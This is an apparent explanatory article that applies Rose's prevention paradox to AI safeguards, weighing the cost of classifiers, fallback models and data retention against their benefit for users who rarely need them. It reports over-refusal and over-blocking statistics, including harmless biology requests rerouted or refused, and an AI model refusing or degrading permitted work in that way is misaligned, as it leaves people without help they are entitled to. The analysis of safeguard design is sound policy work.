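# Why AI safeguards applied to everyone feel costly to users who rarely benefit

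## The prevention paradox and the AI safeguards it describes

The prevention paradox is the observation from epidemiology that a preventive measure can greatly benefit a population while doing very little for any one person who takes part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in 1981 in relation to heart disease. Companies that run large AI systems create the same situation when they apply filters and usage restrictions to every user to stop a very small number of people from causing severe harm.

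In the first weeks after Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, a user who asked it to interpret a blood test would probably have received an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests indicated Fable 5 could offer a would-be weapon maker help available nowhere else, so Anthropic added a filter that kept almost all biology queries from reaching it. The company knew the filter would catch many harmless requests and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An August update let far more everyday health questions through, though questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

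The person with the blood test was never going to build a weapon, but got a worse answer because of the filter. If the filter worked, that person also received a tiny share of the protection it provided, the same share as people who have never used the model.

### Rose's two claims

Rose published the idea in the *British Medical Journal* and made it part of a wider argument in a 1985 paper. That argument starts by distinguishing the question of why one person falls ill from the question of why a whole population has so much of a disease. Rose compared the blood pressures of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. The men varied about as much within each group, perhaps for similar, mainly genetic, reasons, but the whole London range was higher. A researcher could explain every difference among the Londoners and still not know why hypertension was common in London and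 absent among the nomads.

This leads to two claims about prevention, and later writers have called both the "prevention paradox". Rose used the term for a claim about benefit, that a measure that helps the population greatly "offers little to each participating individual". His examples were immunisation and seat belts. Most people who wear a belt on a given day, or in a given decade, would have been all right without it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* uses the term in Rose's sense and adds that public support for such measures may be weak for the same reason.

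Rose also claimed that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* calls this claim the "prevention paradox" and gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the disease burden because there are so many of them.

Rose illustrated the point about cases with figures on Down's syndrome births by the age of the mother.

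| Mother's age | Share of Down's syndrome births | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 51% | 78% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 16% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 11% | 0.95% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 2% | 0.05% | 34.6 |

A mother aged 45 or over has about fifty times the risk of a mother under 30. Yet in 100,000 births, the 78,000 to mothers under 30 produce about 55 cases, while the 1,000 to mothers aged 40 and over produce about 14. Looking only at mothers aged 40 and over would miss 87% of all cases.

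The same figures illustrate the claim about benefit. A hypothetical measure that lowered the risk by a tenth at every age would prevent about 11 of the roughly 108 cases in those 100,000 births, compared with 7 from halving the risk among mothers of 40 and over. But the risk for a mother under 30 would fall only from 0.7 to 0.63 per 1,000, so the measure would have about one chance in 14,000 of making a difference to her.

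One of the two claims can be true when the other is false. The claim about benefit requires only that most participants were unlikely to be harmed in the first place, but the claim about cases depends on how risk is spread across a population and will be false for some harms.

### The population strategy and the high-risk strategy

Rose matched these ideas to two prevention strategies. A high-risk strategy means finding and protecting the people most likely to be harmed, while a population strategy means trying to lower everyone's risk.

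The high-risk strategy comes naturally to doctors, and Rose listed several advantages. The advice suits the person who receives it, which motivates both the patient and the doctor, who would otherwise be interfering with someone who was doing well enough. The strategy concentrates limited time and money where the need is greatest. And if a treatment has much the same side effects for everyone, the balance of benefit to risk is best for those with the most to gain. In one trial, Rose and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, selected about 1,500 smokers with further signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them. The results were excellent, which Rose attributed to the men knowing they had a special reason to stop smoking.

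He weighed this against the cost and difficulty of screening, which doctors would have to repeat as people's condition changed, and which tends to attract those least at risk. Screening also finds many "borderliners", people with a somewhat raised risk for whom doctors have nothing suitable to offer. The strategy leaves the causes of the disease in place, so every generation needs it again. It also requires a few people to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends, which is hard to keep up.

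The most serious limit of targeting only high-risk people is that it is hard to predict who will become ill. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, 22% of men with both early signs of heart disease and the standard risk factors had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all men. Nearly four in five men in this high-risk group still had no heart attack in that time. The group made up 2% of the men and had 12% of the heart attacks, so this test would have missed the men who had the other 88%.

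For AI, this weakness matters more than the arithmetic in the Down's syndrome table. Anthropic justifies its biology filter by the danger from a few actors, including states with weapons programmes. That justification holds even if ordinary users together pose less danger than those few. The company restricts everyone because it cannot reliably identify the dangerous actors, and it notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Rose's claim about benefit therefore applies quite directly to AI misuse, but his claim about cases may not apply at all.

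Rose saw three advantages in the population strategy. It is radical because it goes after the causes that make a disease common. Its potential is also large. Using data from Framingham, a long-running American heart disease study, he calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would correspond to a fall of about 30% in deaths attributable to blood pressure. Finally, it suits the way people behave, because once not smoking is normal, nobody has to keep persuading individuals to abstain.

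The first drawback Rose lists is the small benefit to each person, which leads to poor motivation. He argued that people mostly act for substantial and immediate rewards, and that following health advice is unlikely to make them much healthier by next year. Doctors also become discouraged. Few patients are grateful, because successful prevention means that nothing happens, and many doctors who took up anti-smoking education with enthusiasm found that no more than 5 or 10% of their patients stopped smoking.

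Rose called the last drawback he listed, the ratio of benefit to risk, "worrisome". If each person can expect only a small benefit, a small side effect is enough to cancel it. This happened in a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused only about one fatal complication per thousand people a year. Such a risk can determine whether a mass programme does good or harm, yet may be too small to detect. Rose therefore put the burden of proof on those who want to add a new protection, and asked for less evidence from those who only want to remove a hazard.

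In *Combating Disease Mongering*, the British doctor Iona Heath (2006) wrote that medicine had generally accepted Rose's case for acting on whole populations but lost sight of his warnings. She pointed out that as treatment spreads to people who need it less, more of them must take it for one to benefit, while the rate of side effects stays the same. The side effect of an AI safeguard is a refused or weakened answer. This is usually a minor harm, but it can affect every user, and it needs to be weighed against a benefit that is also tiny for each of them.

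Even people who know Rose's work well can find it hard to apply. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk in favour of population strategies, then was enraged that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why the authorities bothered with people like his friend when there were boy-racers about, a question his own talk had answered. He may have failed to absorb the mathematics, but John also considers the possibility that people have good ethical reasons to care both about those at greatest risk and about the total, and that these reasons sometimes support different policies.

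### The preparedness paradox

The term "prevention paradox" is often used for a related idea, the preparedness paradox, in which people prevent a disaster and observers then conclude from the lack of damage that the threat was never serious. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, little went wrong on the day, and later accounts called the effort an overreaction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used "prevention paradox" for this reaction when critics cited the absence of wider spread as proof that the restrictions had been needless.

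In Rose's paradox, people can correctly judge that a precaution does little for them. A driver who knows all the accident statistics still has very little to gain from wearing a seat belt on tomorrow's journey. The preparedness paradox is an error about what would have happened without the precaution, and better information would correct it. Both can apply to an AI safeguard. A user may correctly see that a filter does almost nothing for them, and may also infer, less soundly, that since no one has used the model to make a weapon, no one could have.

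A year without an attack doesn't show whether a safeguard worked, because we would expect the same result if nobody had been going to attack. Heath made the same complaint about drugs for people who are merely at risk of a disease, where treatment continues whether the drug prevented the disease or the disease was never going to develop. Evidence that a safeguard does any good has to come from something other than the absence of attacks.

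### The kinds of safeguard

A safeguard here means any filter, refusal rule, access condition or monitoring measure meant to stop an AI system from contributing to harm. Several kinds apply to the same conversation at once, and each burdens users differently.

In refusal training, the developer teaches the model itself to decline certain requests during the later stages of training. Its typical fault is over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5, found very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

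The user with the blood test encountered a safety classifier instead, a separate and smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have exactly the same weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. The limits on what the public can get from Fable 5 in biology or hacking therefore come mostly from the systems around the model.

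To build its biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules about which content is allowed, produces training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them. The company describes a spectrum of requests that runs from clearly harmful to plainly innocent. Dual-use requests come after the clearly harmful ones, and their answers could serve either legitimate work or serious harm, as when a vaccine researcher has to grow the pathogen the vaccine targets. A safety margin separates these from the plainly innocent requests, and it contains requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. Harmless requests that the classifier blocks are false positives, and a wide margin produces many of them. Anthropic chose a very wide margin at launch, when Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, described the company as "deliberately more conservative",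 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Classifiers fall somewhere between Rose's two strategies. They screen everybody, as a population measure would, but act only on requests that look risky. Requests in the safety margin are like his borderline patients, except that patients with borderline cholesterol usually went untreated, while borderline requests are handled the same way as clearly risky ones.

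Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user did not write can therefore trigger a block. The classifiers cover biology, offensive hacking, a narrow set of tasks in the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

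Fallback softens the block by sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Flagged biology requests to the Fable models currently go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged offensive hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API have to set up fallback themselves. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that their flagged prompts were otherwise refused outright.

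Data retention is a less noticeable burden on users. The company keeps a record of what they send and receive so that it can look for misuse afterwards. VKTR reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater capability, and promises not to train its models on the data. The stated purposes are to identify complex attacks, to detect jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) that unfold over several requests, and to reduce false positives. Of all these safeguards, retention comes closest to a pure population strategy because it applies to every conversation, suspicious-looking or not.

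Identity checks establish who a user is and, often, whom they work for. They require paperwork and reduce privacy, but they also make trusted access possible, in which a company loosens its safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a Cyber Verification Program. Axios reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, under which only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted use of its models for cybersecurity. Trusted access reverses Rose's high-risk strategy, in which doctors searched a healthy population for the few people in danger and treated them. An AI company instead restricts everyone, then looks for people it can safely exempt.

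## The arithmetic of small benefits and many false positives

Rose's claim about cases is true of some harms and false of others, and two ratios settle which. Suppose a low-risk group has N members, each with a chance r of suffering or causing the harm, and a high-risk group has n members, each with a larger chance R. The low-risk group then produces N × r cases and the high-risk group produces n × R, so:

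Share of cases from the low-risk group = (N × r) ÷ (N × r + n × R)

Low-risk people account for more than half of the cases whenever N ÷ n is greater than R ÷ r, meaning that they outnumber high-risk people by a larger factor than the high-risk people's risk exceeds theirs. In Rose's Down's syndrome figures, mothers under 40 have 99 births for every birth to an older mother, but the older mothers' risk is only about 15 times as high, so the younger mothers have most of the cases.

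A small group can have a very high rate of something and still contribute little to the total. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* (Mannan, 2020) gives a smoking rate of 74% for Australian prisoners, compared with 14.5% for all adults. But prisoners were under 0.2% of the population, so they made up only about 1% of the country's smokers. A campaign confined to prisons would reach people who badly needed it but would barely change the national smoking rate.

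The formula assumes two groups, but most risks rise gradually with exposure, so someone has to choose the cutoff between them. If every extra drink or bet adds the same risk, the many moderate consumers account for the same share of the harm as of the consumption. If each one adds more risk than the last, the heaviest consumers account for far more than their share. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review of the evidence, therefore finds population-wide measures most promising for gambling products whose risk curve is linear or r-shaped, meaning it rises quickly at first and then flattens.

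### Alcohol: counting drinkers or counting occasions

The best-known test of the claim outside heart disease concerns alcohol. *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox* (Kreitman, 1986) used two population surveys and a study of heavy-drinking groups. People who drank more than the recommended "safe limits" were at high risk but accounted for only a minority of alcohol casualties. Kreitman also calculated that if everyone drank about 30% less, the gain would be the same as if every drinker stayed within the limits.

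Ten years later Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996), in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, argued that the result came from classifying people largely by how much they drank on average, as Kreitman had done. When they looked instead at how much people had drunk on the day they came to harm, the paradox disappeared. Spurling and Vinson (2005), in *Alcohol-Related Injuries*, report that of 67 people in the Australian survey who reported harm from intoxication, only 25% were hazardous drinkers by their average intake, but 87% had drunk a hazardous amount that day. Most of the harm came from people who usually drank moderately but had drunk a lot that day.

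Spurling and Vinson then ran their own test on 2,517 injured patients in the emergency departments of one Missouri county. They compared what each patient drank in the six hours before the injury with what the same person drank during the same hours a day earlier. About 7.2% of the patients had drunk an amount that doctors usually consider safe, fewer than five drinks for a man or four for a woman, and this made the odds of injury 2.7 times as high. If the drinking caused the increase, 1.7 of every 2.7 of these injuries, or 4.5% of all injuries, would not have happened without it. Heavier drinking accounted for another 6.1%. Even when the researchers counted occasions, the low-risk ones produced 43% of the injuries due to alcohol and slightly more than half of the major ones. Stockwell's correction weakens the paradox a good deal but doesn't eliminate it in these data.

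An Irish survey shows how the answer changes with the threshold. O’Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues (2019), in *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland*, asked drinkers whether alcohol had caused them any of eight harms in the past year, including money trouble, fights and accidents. Each harm scored one point if it had happened once and two if it had happened more often. The survey defined a heavy session as six or more standard drinks.

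| Type of drinker | Share of drinkers | Harm points per drinker | Share of all harm points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy sessions | 32% | 0.5 | 14% |
| Heavy sessions less than monthly | 31% | 0.9 | 24% |
| Heavy sessions at least monthly | 31% | 1.3 | 35% |
| Dependent on alcohol | 7% | 4.7 | 27% |

If "high-risk" means dependent on alcohol, everyone else outnumbers the high-risk group by 14 to 1, while dependent drinkers have only 5.4 times as many harms each. The lower-risk drinkers therefore account for 73% of the harm, and Rose's claim holds. If "high-risk" also includes people who have a heavy drinking session every month, the rest outnumber them by only 1.7 to 1, but each high-risk drinker has 2.7 times as many harms, so the claim fails. Both calculations use the same people and the same answers. The scoring also slightly favours the claim, because someone who lost money through drink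 every week got the same two points as someone who did so twice.

O'Dwyer and colleagues conclude that Ireland needs measures aimed at the whole population. They cite what researchers call the "second-order" paradox, in which heavy drinking occasions cause most of the damage, but most of them involve people who otherwise drink moderately. A policy aimed only at alcoholics would miss those occasions.

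### Gambling: what counts as harm

The gambling dispute is about the outcome rather than the exposure. In 2016 Matthew Browne and colleagues estimated that, in the Australian state of Victoria, gamblers whom a standard questionnaire classed as low-risk accounted for more of the total loss in quality of life than problem gamblers did. Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, replied that such research could misclassify gamblers as low-risk and confuse behaviour with harm. They also argued that yes-or-no questions understated how often problem gamblers came to harm, and that some of the harms were so mild that they barely counted as harms. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) developed the last objection, arguing that many of the items low-risk gamblers ticked most often seemed to describe time or money diverted from something else, which is true of any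 hobby.

Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, answered that harm has no natural threshold. They followed the World Health Organization's method for measuring disease, in which people rate how much a condition lowers quality of life and can answer "not at all". Trivial harms should therefore count for little or nothing. They also pointed out that Rose's logic requires distinct events that can be counted, such as cases of lung cancer, and that a dozen overlapping complaints from one gambler shouldn't be counted as a dozen cases. They conceded that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling from its harms, which matters most for the mildest harms.

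In *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, Browne and Rockloff (2018) tested the paradox directly by asking 1,524 gamblers about 72 separate harms. The lower-risk groups accounted for more total cases of most harms than problem gamblers did, including losing a job and suffering domestic violence. Some of the rarest and most severe harms were exceptions.

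*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, a 2021 review by Browne, Rawat and colleagues, collects conflicting estimates of how gambling harm is divided between low-risk and problem gamblers. An Australian study based on personal wellbeing attributed 46% of the harm to low-risk gamblers, 39% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15% to problem gamblers. A New South Wales survey that asked only about moderate to severe harms attributed about half to problem gamblers. Delfabbro and colleagues scored the answers of 554 gamblers in several ways and found that the shares depended greatly on where they set the threshold for being "harmed". Browne and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should drop thresholds and measure lost wellbeing on a scale. That is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the weights. In one Victorian study, a problem gambler lost 0.44 on a scale where 1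 is full health and 0 is a life not worth living, and a low-risk gambler lost 0.13. On those weights, low-risk gamblers lose more wellbeing in total once they outnumber problem gamblers by more than 3.4 to 1. If much of the 0.13 is just the ordinary downside of a hobby, that ratio would have to be far higher.

### Misuse and distress

Very few people would use an AI system to make a biological weapon. For this harm, Rose's claim about cases fails wherever one draws the line. An ordinary user has no intention of making a weapon, so r is practically zero, and multiplying it by hundreds of millions of users still gives practically nothing. The claim might hold better for petty misuse, such as writing fake reviews, which could slightly tempt a great many people, but companies don't justify their strictest filters by the danger of fake reviews.

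Mannan notes that the high-risk strategy can be more efficient when a high-risk group produces many of the cases. By that standard, weapon-making is an ideal candidate for targeting, but Anthropic can't target it because it has difficulty telling who the dangerous people are. The case for a universal filter therefore weakens whenever Anthropic gets better at identifying them, which would not be true if the danger came from the mass of users.

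Distress among users is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

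The message figure for suicide uses a wider definition, which includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement greatly affect estimates of something so rare. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is still about 1.2 million people a week.

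These figures count warning signs, not injuries, so they can't settle whether the risk is spread across users or concentrated in a few. But users without explicit signs of suicidal planning outnumber those with them by about 666 to 1, so Rose's claim would hold for suicide unless the people showing signs were more than 666 times as likely to come to harm as everyone else. There is some reason to think the users without these signs matter. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* notes that many people who die by suicide never expressed any intention of it. It also cites a Swedish study of 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. The 84% whose attempt was of a less lethal kind had a lower risk than the rest, with about one in ten later dying by suicide, but they accounted for 74% of the later deaths.

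A safeguard inside a chatbot, however, can prevent only the deaths in which a conversation plays some part. Those probably come disproportionately from conversations in which the person shows some sign of being in danger. As with alcohol, the danger may be concentrated in certain occasions without being concentrated in certain people. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users showing signs of suicidal planning covers a single week. If the same users showed these signs every week, the share over a year would also be 0.15%. If they were entirely different people each week, it would approach 7.8% of a stable user base. The actual yearly share must lie between these figures, and the nearer it is to 7.8%, the less sense it makes to look for a fixed group of vulnerable users.

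Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. Such use is therefore widespread, and only moderately more common among the people most likely to be at risk.

Emotional reliance is more like gambling than suicide. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That threshold is fairly high, so it excludes milder effects. If many people see their friends slightly less because they talk to a chatbot, most of the total harm could fall outside the 0.15%. Someone could equally argue that an evening with a chatbot is no more harmful than an evening with a novel. Gambling researchers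 have argued for years over whether such mild effects count as harm.

Safeguards against misuse and distress also protect different people. A filter on weapons questions mainly prevents harm to people other than the user. A safeguard for distress protects users themselves, as a seat belt protects its wearer, and is closer to what Rose had in mind. This difference affects how much of the benefit users can expect in return for the inconvenience.

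### One dangerous request in a hundred thousand

If a company can't identify dangerous people, it can try to identify dangerous requests. The difficulty is the base rate, the share of requests that are actually dangerous. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 10 million requests, 100 are dangerous. A safety classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, which would be good performance by most standards. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones (0.5% of 9,999,900), or roughly 526 false positives for each dangerous request stopped. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged requests that are dangerous, is 95 ÷ 50,095, or about 0.19%.

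A flag from this classifier still raises the chance that a request is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 527, an increase of some 190 times. The company therefore has good reason to take a flagged request more seriously than an unflagged one, even though the person who sent it is almost certainly innocent. OpenAI explains its own estimates with a similar comparison to medicine. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

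Changing one number at a time shows where improvement would have to come from.

| Invented case, per 10 million requests | Dangerous requests stopped | False positives | False positives per success | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 50,000 | 526 | 0.19% |
| Classifier catches every dangerous request | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 0.20% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 53 | 1.9% |
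| 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 100 | 950 | 50,000 | 53 | 1.9% |

Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would catch only five more dangerous requests. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would reduce the burden by almost as much. Even so, for half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only 95 of 10 million harmless requests, or about one in 105,000. Rose thought the 22% in the heart disease project was a weak basis for prediction, and it is more than a hundred times the figure here.

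### When the protection is worth the false positives

Most flags can be wrong and the safeguard still worth having. Let H be the expected harm that the company averts by stopping one dangerous request, and c the average cost of one false positive. Let F be any fixed cost that everyone bears whether or not the classifier flags them, such as slower answers or the loss of privacy from stored conversations. In the invented example, the safeguard does more good than harm if:

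95 × H > 50,000 × c + F

Dividing by 95 gives the break-even condition:

H > 526 × c + F ÷ 95

For the safeguard to be worthwhile, the harm averted per dangerous request has to exceed about 526 times the cost of a false positive, plus a share of the fixed cost. If a false positive costs its user $2 in lost time, and the fixed cost is a tenth of a cent per request, or $10,000 in all, the harm averted per dangerous request has to exceed about $1,160.

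H is an average over all the dangerous requests that the safeguard stops, most of which would have caused no harm. This makes the test harder to pass than the size of a catastrophe suggests. If one in a million of those requests would otherwise have led to a disaster costing $10 billion, H is $10,000 and the safeguard passes comfortably. If the chance is one in ten million, H is $1,000 and it fails narrowly. Nobody can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two well-informed people could accept every other number in the example and still disagree about whether the safeguard passes.

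H also depends on whether the requester can get the same answer elsewhere. If a library or a rival model would provide it, blocking the request averts very little harm. The 100 dangerous requests are also unlikely to come from 100 separate people. Suppose one person sends them all and 95 are blocked. If the project needs every answer, any one of those blocks is enough to prevent the harm. If it needs only five, the requests that got through may have supplied them, in which case the 95 blocks achieve nothing.

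A filter's average performance can mislead a company deciding how wide to make its safety margin, because a filter can be well worth having and still be much too wide. Suppose a wider margin would catch 98 dangerous requests instead of 95 and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones instead of 0.5%. The average is now about 1,020 false positives per dangerous request caught, which may still look acceptable. But the wider margin stops only three more dangerous requests and adds another 50,000 false positives, or nearly 17,000 for each extra request stopped. If each false positive costs $2, stopping each of those three requests would have to avert more than $33,000 of harm to justify the wider margin.

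### Twenty sessions

A false positive rate that sounds negligible for one request adds up over repeated use. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who sends ten harmless requests in a session has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰) of at least one wrong flag. If sessions are independent, about 64% of users (1 − 0.95²⁰) would be wrongly flagged at least once in 20 sessions. A company can therefore accurately report that 95% of sessions are unaffected even though most of its regular users have been wrongly blocked.

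The calculation assumes that every session carries the same risk, which is unlikely because people return to the same subjects, and a virologist asks about viruses every day while an accountant may never do so. If 1,000 users have 20 sessions each and the average risk is still 5%, about 1,000 of the 20,000 sessions contain a flag. If the risk is the same for everyone, about 640 users have at least one flagged session, and few have more than three. If instead 100 of the users have a 50% chance of a flag in every session and the other 900 have none, the expected total is the same, but practically all of the 100 encounter the safeguard, about ten times each, and the other 900 never do.

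The average rate is the same in both cases, but the first is a small nuisance that most people share, while the second makes the product nearly useless for a tenth of its users. To tell the two cases apart, a company would have to count flags per user as well as flagged sessions.

### A small gain for everyone, or a loss for some

People often defend a safeguard by saying that it places a small burden on each user and benefits everyone. That description can fit a safeguard that leaves every user slightly better off, or one that leaves some users worse off so that other people can be better off, and the total can be the same in both cases.

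The invented example illustrates this if 1 million users send the 10 million requests. If H is $10,000, the safeguard averts $950,000 of harm. The false positives cost $100,000 and the fixed cost is $10,000, which leaves a net gain of $840,000. Who gains depends on whom the safeguard protects and whose requests it flags.

| Who receives the protection | Where the false positives fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
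| The 1 million users, equally | At random | Each user can expect to gain 84 cents |
| The 1 million users, equally | On 10,000 users, five times each | Those users lose about $9 each; the others gain 94 cents |
| 100 million people, including the users | At random | Each user can expect to lose 10 cents; everyone else gains about 1 cent |

The first row shows Rose's paradox in its original form. The expected gain is too small to notice, but a user who understood the arithmetic would choose to have the safeguard. A user who encounters a $2 false positive still ends up worse off, just as someone may take a preventive drug for years and get only the side effects.

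In the other two rows, some people really are worse off, so explaining the arithmetic more clearly would not win them over. The second row resembles the virologist's position. The third is closest to a weapons filter, where users bear all the inconvenience but share the protection with people who have never used the application. Such a safeguard may still be right, but justifying it takes a moral argument about what users owe to others rather than an appeal to their own interests.

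How much a safeguard is worth to someone also depends on what they know about themselves. Rose's middle-aged men couldn't tell which of them would have a heart attack, so a small reduction in risk was worth something to each of them. Most AI users know they will never build a weapon, but they are much less sure whether they will be in despair at some point next year. A safeguard for people in distress can therefore offer something even to users who are well today.

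## What the safeguards cost, and which users pay most

The last section used invented figures for the burden of safeguards, but AI companies and outside testers have published some real ones. The most complete figures are for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. At launch, its classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that in all other sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as the less restricted Mythos 5.

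### Why the filters were so broad

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 the company was no longer sure this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and its models had become much better at practical science. Its example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had never trained it for the task. Gene therapy developers need such predictions, but the same predictions could help someone design a dangerous virus. Hacking raised a similar problem, made harder because criminals can make money from cyberattacks and would therefore keep looking for ways round the filter.

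Anthropic also wanted to release the model soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". How much a biologist lost therefore depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. The alternative was probably a later release, since Anthropic had offered its previous model of this class only to selected partners. In that case, the biologist lost nothing in June and gained a better assistant for everything except biology. But a software engineer who paid the same price got far more for it.

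According to the announcement, most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke. Some users complained that harmless requests had stopped a session partway through a task. Even after the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

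Anthropic withdrew the model under a US government order on 12 June and restored it on 1 July (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). The restored model had another new classifier, and Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the classifier might add false positives.

### Sessions, tasks and questions

The 5% figure is neither the chance that any one question will trigger the filter nor the share of users who ever encounter it. Other counts of the same model's fallbacks and refusals gave very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several from outside testers, including the benchmarking firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. The technical report Anthropic published with the model contains two more.

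| Who counted | What they counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Anthropic | Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that met a refusal | 0.01% through the API, 0.49% in the Claude app |
| Anthropic | Attempts at coding tasks in Terminal-Bench | 20.9% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ability | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
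| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures can all be correct, because errors add up over the steps of a long task as they do over repeated sessions. At the 0.5% rate in the invented example, classifiers would interrupt about 21% of tasks that took 47 independent steps (1 − 0.995⁴⁷). People who give an AI agent a day's work are therefore more likely to have a task interrupted than people who ask it one question at a time.

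The very low refusal rates in the second row come from a test of single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A prompt that fell back to Opus 4.8 and got an answer would presumably not count as a refusal. Most of the burden with Fable 5 therefore seems to come from the classifiers, and little from refusal training.

None of the figures is a count of users, though the Vals AI result suggests that specialists encounter the filter constantly. Anthropic published its figure on launch day, so the data must have come from people with early access, who may not have been typical users.

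Later figures would also be hard to interpret, because a biologist who finds that Fable 5 will not help with biology may take that work elsewhere. The fallback rate would then fall, although the biologist had gained nothing. To find out how often this happens, a company would have to follow users flagged in their first weeks and see whether they kept bringing the same kind of work.

Anthropic has said that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and advanced AI development. It gave no numbers and did not say whether blocking a virologist's legitimate question, which the filter does on purpose, counts as an error. If such blocks don't count, the company could report a very low false positive rate in biology while turning away most professional biologists.

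### What a fallback takes away

An answer from Opus 4.8 is usually much better than a refusal. Vals AI measured the difference by scoring Fable 5 twice, once with the substitute answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On the firm's overall index, which averages over all kinds of work, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But a scientist using software without a fallback would have lost answers to more than a third of the science questions.

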